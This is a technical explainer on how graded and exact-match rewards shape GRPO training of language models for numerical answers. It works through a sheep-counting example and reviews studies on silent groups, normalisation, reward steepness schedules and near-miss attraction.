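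Normalisation also changes which answer squared error favours. Suppose a group contains only the answers 12 and 14. After normalisation, the advantages depend on which answer is closer to the truth and how often each appears, but not on how much closer it is. The truth is 10 or 12 for 65% of the photographs, and 12 is the closer answer for those. GRPO therefore moves the model towards 12, although 14 has the better expected reward. When one of the two answers in a group is the median, it is at least as close to the truth as the other at least half the time, so GRPO never favours the other answer. In groups with more distinct answers, the sizes of the errors matter again, and GRPO can favour an answer other than the median. Exact match still favours the mode in a two-answer group, because the group produces an update only when one of the answers is right.

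This pull towards the median may help explain a result of Chen and colleagues, who trained models on 100 tabular datasets with negative squared error as the reward. In one configuration, GRPO gave a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of 0.563. Removing the division reduced it to 0.548, while removing the clipping or changing the baseline made almost no difference. They suspect that the division biases the updates. A shift from the mean towards the median would be such a bias, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

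### Choosing the target after training

When a model still varies its answers, one can also choose the target without retraining, by sampling many answers to the same question and combining them. If the samples reflect the model's uncertainty about the sheep, the most frequent answer will tend to be 10, the median 12 and the mean 14. For relative error, the target is given by a median that weights each sample by one over its value.

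Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general method in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*. They treat each sampled answer as possibly correct and choose the number with the best average score against all of them. That number is the mean of the samples for squared error and the median for absolute error. They point out that the model's most probable answer, the usual choice, is optimal only for exact match.

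They tested the method on three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google language model. The tasks were to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 and to predict the star rating of a product review. The table compares greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with a combination of 16 samples that gives more weight to those with higher probability under the model.

| Model size | Similarity: RMSE, greedy | Similarity: RMSE, mean of 16 | Stars: MAE, greedy | Stars: MAE, median of 16 |
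|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Middle | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

Combining samples reduced the error in every case, by about 5% at most. The gain was smallest for the largest model, only 1% on star ratings. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models sometimes spread their answers less, which leaves less room for the mean or median to differ from the most probable answer.

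The same logic applies to a vote among several models. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which combines the forecasts of many language models, uses a majority vote for categories and the median for numbers. A majority vote on numbers would instead favor exact accuracy. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the winner of a majority vote among a model's samples converges to the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows. Convergence can be slow when two answers are close in probability. In the sheep example, 20 would get more votes than 10 in roughly a third of sets of 16 samples.

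These methods depend on samples that represent the real uncertainty. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the mean of 128 samples usually had a lower RMSE than the median, as the theory predicts. But after fine-tuning with the distance-based DIST² Loss, the mean had an RMSE of 0.581 and the median 0.546. A few extreme samples can shift the mean a lot, so the median can be safer even when answers are scored by squared error.

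Reinforcement learning removes part of the spread that combining samples relies on. Chen and colleagues report that the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their spread, fell by more than half during training on one dataset. Across the 100 datasets, the gap between median and mean also shrank:

| Model | RMSE, median of 128 samples | RMSE, mean of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.548 | 0.533 |
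| After GRPO | 0.532 | 0.527 |
| After ReMax | 0.519 | 0.515 |

Taking the mean of the starting model's samples instead of the median reduced the error by 0.016, about as much as GRPO training did when the median was used throughout. When the mean was used throughout, GRPO reduced the error by only 0.006, while ReMax, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, still reduced it by 0.018. A fair test of a graded reward therefore allows the same options for combining samples before and after training, since part of an apparent gain from training may be available without it.

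Averaging more samples helps little if each answer is already an average. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models that grade text, and computes each grade as the mean of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Averaging ten grades instead of using one reduced the RMSE only from 0.968 to 0.964.

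## When does a graded reward give a signal that exact match lacks?

Under exact match, GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. If it samples $G$ answers independently, the probability that none of them is correct is

$$(1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.02$ and eight samples, the probability that every sample is wrong is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. In those groups, all eight rewards and advantages are 0. The table gives the probability for other success rates and group sizes.

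| Chance that one answer is correct | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

A group in which every answer is correct also gives no signal, and this happens with probability $p^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call both kinds of group silent. They estimated how often silent groups would occur on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. With eight samples per problem, 44% of groups would be silent, and with 64 samples, 17% would. They count 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size because the model solved them either never or every time. That figure is probably too high, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt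 has a 27% chance of failing all 64.

Silent groups can be even more common in practice. Tattersall (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply numbers of two to five digits in *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, using an exact-match reward and eight samples per problem. Of the 11,840 problems in the first run, 58.7% produced silent groups. Most of these were hard problems that the model always got wrong early in training, and easy ones that it always got right later.

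A silent group can still change the model, because the penalty for drifting from the starting point still pulls the model back towards it. When Tattersall switched off this penalty for silent groups only, accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers rose from 24% to 60%. This compares one run with the penalty to one without it, but the run with the penalty also collapsed to 0% on the harder problems partway through, and the other did not.

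*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong groups at a training checkpoint and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that such groups hinder training, because a weaker model fails more questions anyway.

### Learning from an all-wrong group

Suppose the true count is 40 sheep and the model answers 38, 36, 30 and 28. Exact match gives all four answers 0. A simple graded reward is 1 minus the relative error, with a floor at 0:

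| Sampled answer | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.75 | −0.73 |
| 28 | 0.70 | −1.21 |

The update makes 38 and 36 more likely and 30 and 28 less likely. If many such updates raise the model's counts until 40 starts to appear, exact match would also reward some answers. If the chance of a correct answer rose from 2% to 10%, the share of all-wrong groups would fall from 85% to 43%.

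Whether a graded reward adds a useful signal depends on whether near misses have something in common with correct answers. In counting they often do, since a model that skips fewer sheep gets closer to the total. In arithmetic the two can be only loosely related. Tattersall prints one model's attempt at 27,953 × 68,959, in which two of the five partial products are wrong. The final answer is off by only 0.05%, so the graded reward above would be 0.9995. The same kind of slip in a larger partial product would have reduced the reward far more, even though the model's method would have been no worse.

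A graded reward also gives no signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, for example when all eight are 38. The same is true when all the answers are correct, so a graded reward adds nothing on questions that the model has already mastered.

The case for partial credit is strongest when the answer is a measurement. A model estimating a distance of 2.73 metres will rarely get the second decimal right, so the probability $p$ of an exact match is close to zero even for a good model. A tolerance reward can be enough here. If a quarter of the answers fall within the margin, the probability that a group of eight has none is $0.75^8$, or 10%. Once all the answers in a group are within the margin, the tolerance reward gives no signal, but a graded reward still distinguishes between them.

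### Other ways to get a signal

The remedies other than partial credit keep exact match as the target, and the most direct is to sample more answers. At a success rate of 2%, 35 samples give an even chance of at least one correct answer, and 149 give a 95% chance. Bay and Yearick also calculate the size of the average update relative to that of a very large group. For a question with a 5% success rate, eight samples give 54% of the full update, and reaching 95% takes 69. For a question with a 50% success rate, 11 samples are enough to reach 95%.

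Another remedy is to filter the questions. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built on GRPO, samples more questions than it needs and drops those whose answers are all right or all wrong. With this filter, training reached the same performance in fewer steps, but each step requires more sampling. At a success rate of 2%, only 15% of groups of eight answers pass the filter, so each usable group requires sampling about 54 answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter discards most groups from the hardest questions, concentrating training on those of medium difficulty. It instead draws more samples for hard questions.

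Tattersall tried the *DAPO* recipe on multiplication and got 50% accuracy on five-digit products, compared with 60% without it. But besides filtering, this run changed the clipping, added a penalty for long answers, removed the drift penalty and used smaller batches, so we can infer little about the effect of filtering alone.

Training can also start with easier problems. Tattersall grouped the problems by the number of digits in each factor and drew more often from the groups where about half of the model's recent answers were correct. As the model improved, the most frequent problems shifted from two-digit to five-digit products. The trained model answered 69 of 100 test questions on five-digit products correctly, compared with 60 for the same method with uniform sampling.

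None of these methods can help with a question that the model never answers correctly, though practice on easier questions may eventually enable the model to answer it. A graded reward can produce an update on such a question immediately, without extra samples, but it can also change which answer the model learns to give when it is uncertain.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does to partial credit

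When a group does contain the exact answer, a graded reward can weaken the signal favouring that answer. The next table uses the group 40, 38, 30 and 80 again, with the same reward of 1 minus the relative error.

| Sampled answer | Graded reward | Advantage, graded | Advantage, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.73 |
| 38 | 0.95 | 0.69 | −0.58 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.58 |
| 80 | 0 | −1.68 | −0.58 |

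The exact answer's advantage is less than half its value under exact match, and the advantage of 38 is almost as large as the exact answer's. Training also reinforces 30, as it does under Wang and colleagues' linear reward, because the answer 80 lowers the mean reward and widens the spread of rewards. If 80 were replaced by 20, the advantage of 30 would be −0.25, although its reward would be the same.

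*CoRPO* (2025) considers it a flaw that GRPO can give a wrong answer a positive advantage, and argues that this should never happen. Applied strictly, that rule would also remove the benefit of partial credit when every answer in a group is wrong, because the update then works by reinforcing the least bad answers. Whether reinforcing them can lead a model to keep producing near misses instead of correct answers is a separate question.

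Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose two answers earn 0.99 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.985 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. If the true count is 100 sheep, choosing 99 over 98 therefore counts as much as choosing 100 over 200. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point, noting that GRPO treats rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 like rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

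The harm from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards depends on whether small differences between rewards mean anything. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus random error. When the answers are similar in quality, the division mostly magnifies the error. Removing the division improved results when another model supplied the scores, but made no difference on mathematics with 0/1 rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the update. The bound grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks, but it is zero when its noise term is zero.

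A program that compares two numbers adds no random error, and 99 is closer to 100 than 98 is. The amplification can even help the model get from a near miss to the exact answer. But one answer may be closer by luck, or the reference number for a large flock may itself be off by a few sheep. In either case, the model gets a full-strength update from a difference that has little to do with how well it counted.

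A composite reward is more useful under the division, because partial credit then has its full effect when every answer in the group is wrong and little effect otherwise. Suppose nine tenths of the reward is for the exact answer and one tenth is graded. In the group 40, 38, 30 and 80, the advantages are 1.73, −0.48, −0.53 and −0.71, nearly the same as under exact match. In the all-wrong group 38, 36, 30 and 28, where exact match gives no signal, no answer gets the bonus and the factor of one tenth cancels in the division, so the advantages are the same as under a fully graded reward.

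Because of the same cancellation, partial credit can have a large effect even when its weight is small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect for language-model agents, which act over many steps. When every attempt in a group fails, a minor extra reward can dominate the advantages regardless of its weight.

### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. They also remove GRPO's division by response length. That division reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers.

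Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation because doing so gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Bay and Yearick work out this effect for 0/1 rewards. If the standard deviation of a group's rewards is $s$, the size of its update is proportional to $s$ in GRPO and to $s^2$ in Dr. GRPO. A group of eight answers with one correct therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

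Bay and Yearick also simulated training with 0/1 rewards on 6,000 problems, using one adjustable number per problem instead of a language model. The average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO, though neither method gets a training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong.

With a graded reward, dropping the division by the standard deviation makes larger reward gaps produce larger advantages again. Rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 now give advantages of ±0.005, while 1 and 0 give ±0.5. The proportions within a group stay the same, however. The sheep group 40, 38, 30 and 80 has advantages of 0.325, 0.275, 0.075 and −0.675, so 38 still gets 85% of the exact answer's advantage, and training still reinforces 30. The change also weakens the partial credit in a composite reward. When a tenth of the reward is graded, the largest advantage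 in the all-wrong group falls to 0.0125, compared with 0.71 for the exact answer in the other group.

Liu, Chen and colleagues used an exact-match reward, so their experiments don't test any of this. Dr. GRPO kept accuracy on mathematics about the same and made wrong responses much shorter, which they attribute to removing the division by length.

Evidence from graded rewards mostly favours dropping the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without it, but only tested this on open-ended tasks. On numerical answers, Chen and colleagues found slightly lower error without it in their tabular experiments. *Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for reasoning, found that dropping the division mattered when rewards within a group were nearly identical, but made little difference when they still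 varied widely.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues for keeping the division because it adapts the step size to each question. The paper reports more stable training with it on synthetic tasks and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

As a compromise, *TreeRPO* (2025) divides by $m(1-m)$ instead of the measured spread, where $m$ is the group's mean reward. Rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 then give advantages of ±0.34, and rewards of 1 and 0 give ±2. The larger gap counts about six times as much as the smaller one. In GRPO the two gaps count equally, and in Dr. GRPO the larger counts a hundred times as much.

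### The "Smooth Operator" experiment

*Smooth Operator*, which Jiao and colleagues published in January 2026, addresses both problems, the silent groups and the loss of scale. It trains vision-language models to judge distances, depths and sizes in indoor scenes. The reward is the sigmoid of the squared error described earlier, and its steepness $k$ follows an S-shaped schedule:

$$k(t) = 1 + \frac{99}{1+\exp\big(-10\,(t/T - 0.5)\big)}$$

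Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. $k$ is about 2 at the start of training, 9 a quarter of the way through, 50 halfway through and 99 at the end. For a distance in metres, an answer that is off by 50 cm gets a reward of about 0.79 at the start, 0.2 a quarter of the way through and almost zero from halfway on.

For counts, an answer that is off by $n$ first gets a score of $\exp(-n)$, and the logarithm of this score gives the error that enters the sigmoid. With plausible values for the scaling constants, a count that is off by one still gets a reward of about 0.8 at $k = 100$, so the reward for counts stays much further from exact match than the squared-error formula would suggest.

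The second change is to the advantage. After the usual GRPO calculation, Jiao and colleagues multiply each answer's advantage by its own reward:

$$A_i' = \frac{R_i - m}{s} \cdot r_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward, weighted nine tenths on $r_i$ and one tenth on a format reward, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's total rewards. The factor $r_i$ is meant to restore the absolute accuracy that the division removes.

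The training data were 50,000 questions drawn from existing spatial-reasoning datasets and annotated 3D scans. Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained for a single pass through the data, with eight answers sampled per question. The main test was VSI-Bench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark of indoor videos. Its average score covers four kinds of numerical question, scored by mean relative accuracy (MRA), and four kinds of multiple-choice question. The average can rise because numerical estimates get closer, even if no more of them are exact.

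The 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.0%, up from 32.7% before training. A model of the same size trained by supervised fine-tuning on 4.1 million examples scored 60.6%. The full method was also ahead of standard GRPO at every amount of data:

| Training questions | Standard GRPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44.9% | 51.4% |
| 20,000 | 48.6% | 57.6% |
| 50,000 | 54.4% | 60.0% |

Jiao and colleagues describe this as a fivefold gain in data efficiency, because 51.4% with 10,000 questions nearly matches the baseline's 54.4% with 50,000. By linear interpolation between its last two results, the baseline would reach 51.4% at about 34,000 questions, which would make the gain closer to threefold.

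The standard GRPO baseline used a 0/1 reward. The headline comparison therefore changes the reward, the advantage and the schedule for $k$ together. Another table adds them one at a time:

| Training method | VSI-Bench | Steps to reach 95% of peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.7% | – |
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 54.4% | 310 |
| GRPO, sigmoid reward with fixed $k$ | 53.8% | 390 |
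| Same, with the multiplied advantage | 55.4% | 250 |
| Same, with $k$ rising in a straight line | 58.9% | 150 |
| Same, with $k$ rising along an S-curve | 60.0% | 130 |

Replacing the 0/1 reward with a graded one alone lowered the score by 0.6 points and slowed training. Adding the multiplier then raised the score by 1.6 points. Most of the final gain, 4.6 points, came from letting $k$ rise.

The steepness $k$ at both ends of the schedule also mattered. Raising $k$ only to 25 gave a score of 54.8%, barely above the 0/1 baseline, and raising it to 400 gave 57.9%. Starting at $k = 5$ instead of 1 reduced the score to 54.5%, even though the normal schedule passes 5 within the first fifth of training. The exact shape of the curve hardly mattered, since a reward based on the hyperbolic tangent scored 59.9%. Using only the absolute reward, without comparing answers within the group, gave 43.1%.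 Squaring the multiplier shrank the updates almost to zero and left the model at 49.7%, the same as supervised fine-tuning.

### Does the multiplier rescue near misses?

Jiao and colleagues attribute their results to recovering near misses that standard GRPO wastes. With a 0/1 reward, standard GRPO does waste the near misses in an all-wrong group, because every answer there has an advantage of zero. But their method can't recover them either, because it multiplies the advantage, which stays zero.

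With the sigmoid reward, near misses already have non-zero advantages under plain GRPO, however low their rewards are. The multiplier is never greater than 1, so it cannot increase them. If the best answer in a poor group has an advantage of 1.2 and a reward of 0.05, multiplication reduces its advantage to 0.06. The paper's appendix proves that updates shrink when rewards are low, and states that the multiplier "effectively filters out gradients from low-quality 'near-miss' samples". Any benefit from near misses must therefore come from the smooth reward, and training with that reward alone scored slightly below the 0/1 baseline.

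The multiplier may help for another reason. For the sheep group 40, 38, 30 and 80 with the simple graded reward, it changes the advantages from 0.81, 0.69, 0.19 and −1.68 to 0.81, 0.65, 0.14 and 0. The worst answer no longer receives a direct penalty and loses probability only because the others gain. Across questions, the multiplier shifts weight from questions on which every answer is poor to questions the model already answers fairly well. That could make training steadier, but it means the model learns less from failures rather than more. The multiplier also leaves trivial differences amplified, since two answers with rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 have advantages of 1 and −1 without it and 0.99 and −0.98 with it.

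The rising steepness is a more likely explanation for the recovery. A lenient reward early in training separates poor answers from very poor ones, and a strict one later separates good answers from excellent ones. The drop in score when $k$ starts at 5 fits this explanation. But every run with a rising $k$ in the step-by-step comparison also used the multiplier, so the benefit of the schedule alone is unknown. A run of plain GRPO with the sharpening reward would isolate it. A table on the strength of the multiplier lists a run with the multiplier switched off, at 54.4%, but that run is labelled "GRPO" and has the same score as the 0/1 baseline, so it is probably that baseline.

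## Can rewarding near misses make exact answers rarer?

When a group contains no exact answer, a graded reward makes the closest answers more likely. The model may then learn to give the exact answer, or it may keep giving near misses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can keep giving near misses even though the exact answer earns a higher reward.

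### Common answers gain the most

In the simplest case of their theory, each possible answer has its own score, unaffected by training on the others, as in the simplified counting model described earlier. The score of an answer $y$ then grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. The difference in brackets is the advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

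Suppose a photograph shows 40 sheep. The model answers 40 with probability 0.01, 38 with probability 0.30 and other counts with probability 0.69. A graded reward gives 1 for 40, 0.7 for 38 and 0 for the rest, so the average reward is 0.22. Under exact match, the average is 0.01.

| Answer | Growth of score, graded reward | Growth of score, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 × 0.78 = 0.0078 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
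| 38 | 0.30 × 0.48 = 0.144 | 0.30 × −0.01 = −0.003 |
| All others together | 0.69 × −0.22 = −0.152 | 0.69 × −0.01 = −0.0069 |

With the graded reward, the score for the answer 38 grows about 18 times as fast as the score for 40, even though 40 has the larger advantage. Under exact match, the score for 38 shrinks.

The score of 40 rises in both cases, but its probability may not, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If there are 69 other counts with a probability of 0.01 each, the graded reward initially lowers the probability of 40 at a relative rate of 3.4% per unit of training time. Exact match raises it at a rate of 1.1%.

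The same thing happens in sampled groups. With these probabilities, 87% of groups of eight answers contain at least one 38 but no 40. In those groups, the graded reward reinforces 38, while exact match gives no signal.

More signal at the start therefore doesn't guarantee faster learning. In the example, the graded reward has 11 times the variance of the exact-match reward. Shang and colleagues make the same observation about their own theorem, noting that the variance starts higher when the near miss earns partial credit, then collapses as the model concentrates on that answer. Once a model answers 38 in 99% of its attempts, 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain only that answer, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO.

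### How far the proof reaches

The idea is older than language-model training with GRPO. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, makes the result of training sensitive to its starting point, an effect they called a "softmax gravity well". According to Shang and colleagues, that work proved that a model concentrated on a mediocre answer takes a long time to leave it, but did not show when a model would become concentrated on such an answer.

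Their own theorem compares two rewards that differ only in the score they give one mediocre answer. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the best answer. If the mediocre answer gets partial credit, training takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ to come close to the best possible reward. If it gets the minimum score, time on the order of $p^{-1}$ is enough. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but slowly. Making the best answer a thousand times rarer at the start raises the ratio only by a factor of 1.7, though the real delay can exceed the guarantee.

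The proof needs strong assumptions:

- There is a single prompt with a finite set of answers.
- The model is a linear softmax policy, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features.
- Training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, instead of estimating it from samples.
- In the main theorem, the answers have no features in common.

The detailed version also requires the mediocre answer to start with a probability of at least 88%. The theorem doesn't cover the sheep example, where 38 starts at 30%, and only the growth formula applies there. The effect doesn't seem to need such an extreme start, since one of the paper's simulations stalls in the same way when the mediocre answer starts at 50% and the best one at 5%. Similar delays occur in another set of simulations that uses sampled answers instead of exact gradients.

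### Two constraints, one easier than the other

Shang and colleagues also trained a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each, such as "the response must start with a verb". One reward was 0.5 for each constraint a response satisfied. The other was 1 if the response satisfied both and 0 otherwise. The model generated 96 responses per prompt, and training ran for 1,000 steps.

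When the model began with about the same chance of satisfying either constraint, both rewards usually worked well. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, the partial reward could lead the model to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs. In the other half it learned neither, because responses that satisfied both were too rare at the start. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct behaved similarly.

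Shang and colleagues tried many pairs of constraints and present those they considered representative, so the results show that the failure occurs but not how often. They measured success on the training batches. In separate experiments, where learned reward models scored the responses, they also report results on test prompts, which barely differed from the training results. With one reward model, the gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.374 on training prompts and 0.369 on test prompts. This makes it less likely that the constraint results are specific to the training prompts, but the comparison didn't include the constraint experiments.

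Satisfying one of two constraints also differs from giving a number that is slightly off. The model can learn to satisfy the second constraint while still satisfying the first, but it has to stop answering 38 to give the correct answer, 40.

### Exact coordinates for geometric figures

In a closer case, a June 2026 study by Cabral and colleagues, the model's numbers must be right to within a small tolerance. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads a description of a figure, such as a circle inside a square with a pentagon inside the circle. It writes a short Python program that outputs the coordinates of every point and the radius of every circle. A checker called PyGeoX then calculates a residual for each constraint, a measure of how far the figure violates it. A figure counts as solved if the squared residuals add up to less than 0.001. Hard problems have about 16 constraints.

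They trained the model with GRPO on about 10,000 problems of medium difficulty, with eight answers per problem, and compared five rewards:

- The success-only reward pays 1 for a solved figure and 0 otherwise, which makes it a tolerance reward with a very narrow margin.
- The per-constraint reward adds up a separate score for each constraint, $\exp(-r_i/0.1)$, where $r_i$ is the residual.
- The global reward is $\exp(-S/10)$, where $S$ is the sum of all squared residuals.
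- Two composite rewards add a success bonus to either graded reward, and subtract a penalty for degenerate figures, such as one with all its points in the same place.

The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt. There are 100 problems at each level of difficulty, and 86 more adapted from middle-school geometry.

| Reward used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard | School |
|---|---|---|---|---|
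| None (the starting model) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Per-constraint | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Global | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Success-only | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Composite, per-constraint | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Composite, global | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

On hard problems, training with a graded reward alone roughly halved the model's solving rate, while the success-only reward nearly doubled it. The per-constraint composite did best, but it led success-only by just six problems out of 100 in a single training run, which could be chance.

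Cabral and colleagues attribute the poor results of the graded rewards to a plateau. A figure that satisfies 14 of 16 constraints earns at least 87.5% of the per-constraint reward, so the model gains little by fixing the last two. In the composite reward, the graded part is worth up to 6 points and the bonus 4, so the same figure earns 5.25 points out of 10 if the last two constraints are badly violated.

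This only loosely resembles attraction to near misses. Graded training slightly raised the solving rate on medium problems, the kind used in training. The starting model already solved 37% of those, so exact solutions weren't rare on average, although they may have been on many individual problems. The study doesn't report whether nearly correct figures became more common. Both composites add the penalty for degenerate figures along with the bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the bonus.

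Cabral and colleagues also used the same rewards in supervised fine-tuning, as weights on 15,666 solutions written by a larger model. The per-constraint reward gave a solving rate of 0.23 on hard problems, the same as the success-only reward and above the starting model's 0.18. This fits the idea that the harm comes from a model learning from its own near misses, because the examples in supervised fine-tuning stay fixed even if the model starts producing more near misses.

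### One large error can hide the rest

The global composite solved 18% of the hard problems and the per-constraint composite 41%, with the same bonus and penalty. The difference lies in how the two combine errors. Consider a hard problem with 16 constraints:

| Figure | Global reward | Per-constraint reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 constraints perfect, one off by 10 | 0.00005 | 0.94 |
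| All 16 constraints off by 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Squaring makes the one large residual dominate the sum, and the exponential then reduces the whole reward almost to zero, so the figure gets no credit for its 15 correct constraints. A figure with every constraint wrong by a moderate amount gets a far higher reward, so training on the global reward can favour it over the nearly solved figure. The global reward is also almost flat near a solution. A figure whose squared residuals sum to 0.1, a hundred times the limit, still gets 0.99.

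Cabral and colleagues scored 3,893 partly correct figures with both rewards. The global reward was below 0.1 for 60% of them and above 0.9 for 21%, while the per-constraint reward was between 0.1 and 0.9 for 97%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so even tiny rewards produce a full-sized update as long as they differ. The training signal for partly correct figures disappears when the same group also contains a figure with a much higher reward, because the update then treats them the same as worthless ones. The paper's conclusion that the global reward removes the training signal from most partial solutions is therefore too strong for GRPO.

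The problem arises when one reward covers several numbers, such as coordinates or a list of measurements. A single-number answer has only one error, so there is no other error for it to mask.

### When near misses lead to the exact answer

Everything in the sheep example so far assumes that learning to answer 38 doesn't affect the score of 40. In a neural network it usually does. If the two answers have similar features, training on 38 also changes the score of 40, and the growth of that score becomes

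$$0.0078 + 0.144\,c$$

The second term is the growth of 38 multiplied by the similarity $c$, which is 0 when the two answers share no features and 1 when their features are identical. Rewarding the near miss can now make 40 more likely, and the effect is large because 38 is so common. If the other counts share no features with either answer, the probability of 40 rises from the start whenever $c$ is above about 0.24. At $c = 0.5$ it rises by 3.6% per unit of training time, compared with 0.8% under exact match.

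Shang and colleagues prove that when a near miss and the exact answer are similar enough, partial credit for the near miss no longer keeps the model from reaching the exact answer. Under further conditions, withholding that credit makes training fail, because every penalty on the near miss also makes the exact answer less likely. If the two answers' features point in opposite directions, training instead stalls for longer, and the model may never reach the exact answer.

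For numerical answers, how similar a near miss is to an exact answer depends largely on how the model arrives at the number. If a model counts the sheep in a picture row by row and skips two, most of its reasoning is the same as in a correct count, and reinforcing it is likely to help. If the model instead guesses "about 40" without counting, it may often be close, but reinforcing the guess makes careful counting less likely.

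Multiplication has the same kind of shortcut. The product 27,953 × 68,959 is 1,927,610,927. Rounding the factors to 28,000 and 69,000 gives 1,932,000,000, which is off by 0.23%. A reward of 1 minus the relative error gives this estimate 0.998. A model that works through the full multiplication but gets the second digit wrong, writing 1,827,610,927, gets 0.948. The graded reward is therefore higher for a method that almost never gives the exact answer than for one that needs a single correction.

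Shang and colleagues' experiments with constraints also suggest that the outcome doesn't depend only on starting probabilities. For some other pairs, Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints under partial credit even though one was much easier at the start. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in some of these cases and failed in others. Shang and colleagues didn't measure how similar the responses were, so shared features are a plausible but untested explanation.

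### Why the theorem on harmless shaping doesn't apply

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) has a well-known result on when reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to guide a learner, does no harm. If a learner can return to an earlier state and collect the same extra reward again, it may go round in circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) therefore recommend that the extra rewards around any such loop add up to zero.

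Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. The potential $\Phi$ gives every state a number, such as an estimate of how promising it is, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. They also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in general.

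Partial credit for a final answer might seem to fit this form, with closeness as the potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why it doesn't. Over a whole episode of $N$ steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the total extra reward is

$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is the same whatever the learner does, so its potential can't change which behaviour is best. The final state $s_N$ depends on the learner's choices, so the guarantee holds only if that state's potential is zero. In one of Grześ's examples, a learner can end in a state worth 0 or a state worth 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively and there is no discount, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so ending in the state worth 0 becomes the best behaviour.

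For the sheep question, the final state is the finished answer, so a reward of 0.7 for 38 gives that state a potential of 0.7, whereas the theorem requires zero. If the final potential is zero, the total extra reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every answer to the prompt, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean. Shaping that satisfies the theorem can guide an algorithm that rewards individual steps, but it has no effect on one that gives each answer a single total reward.

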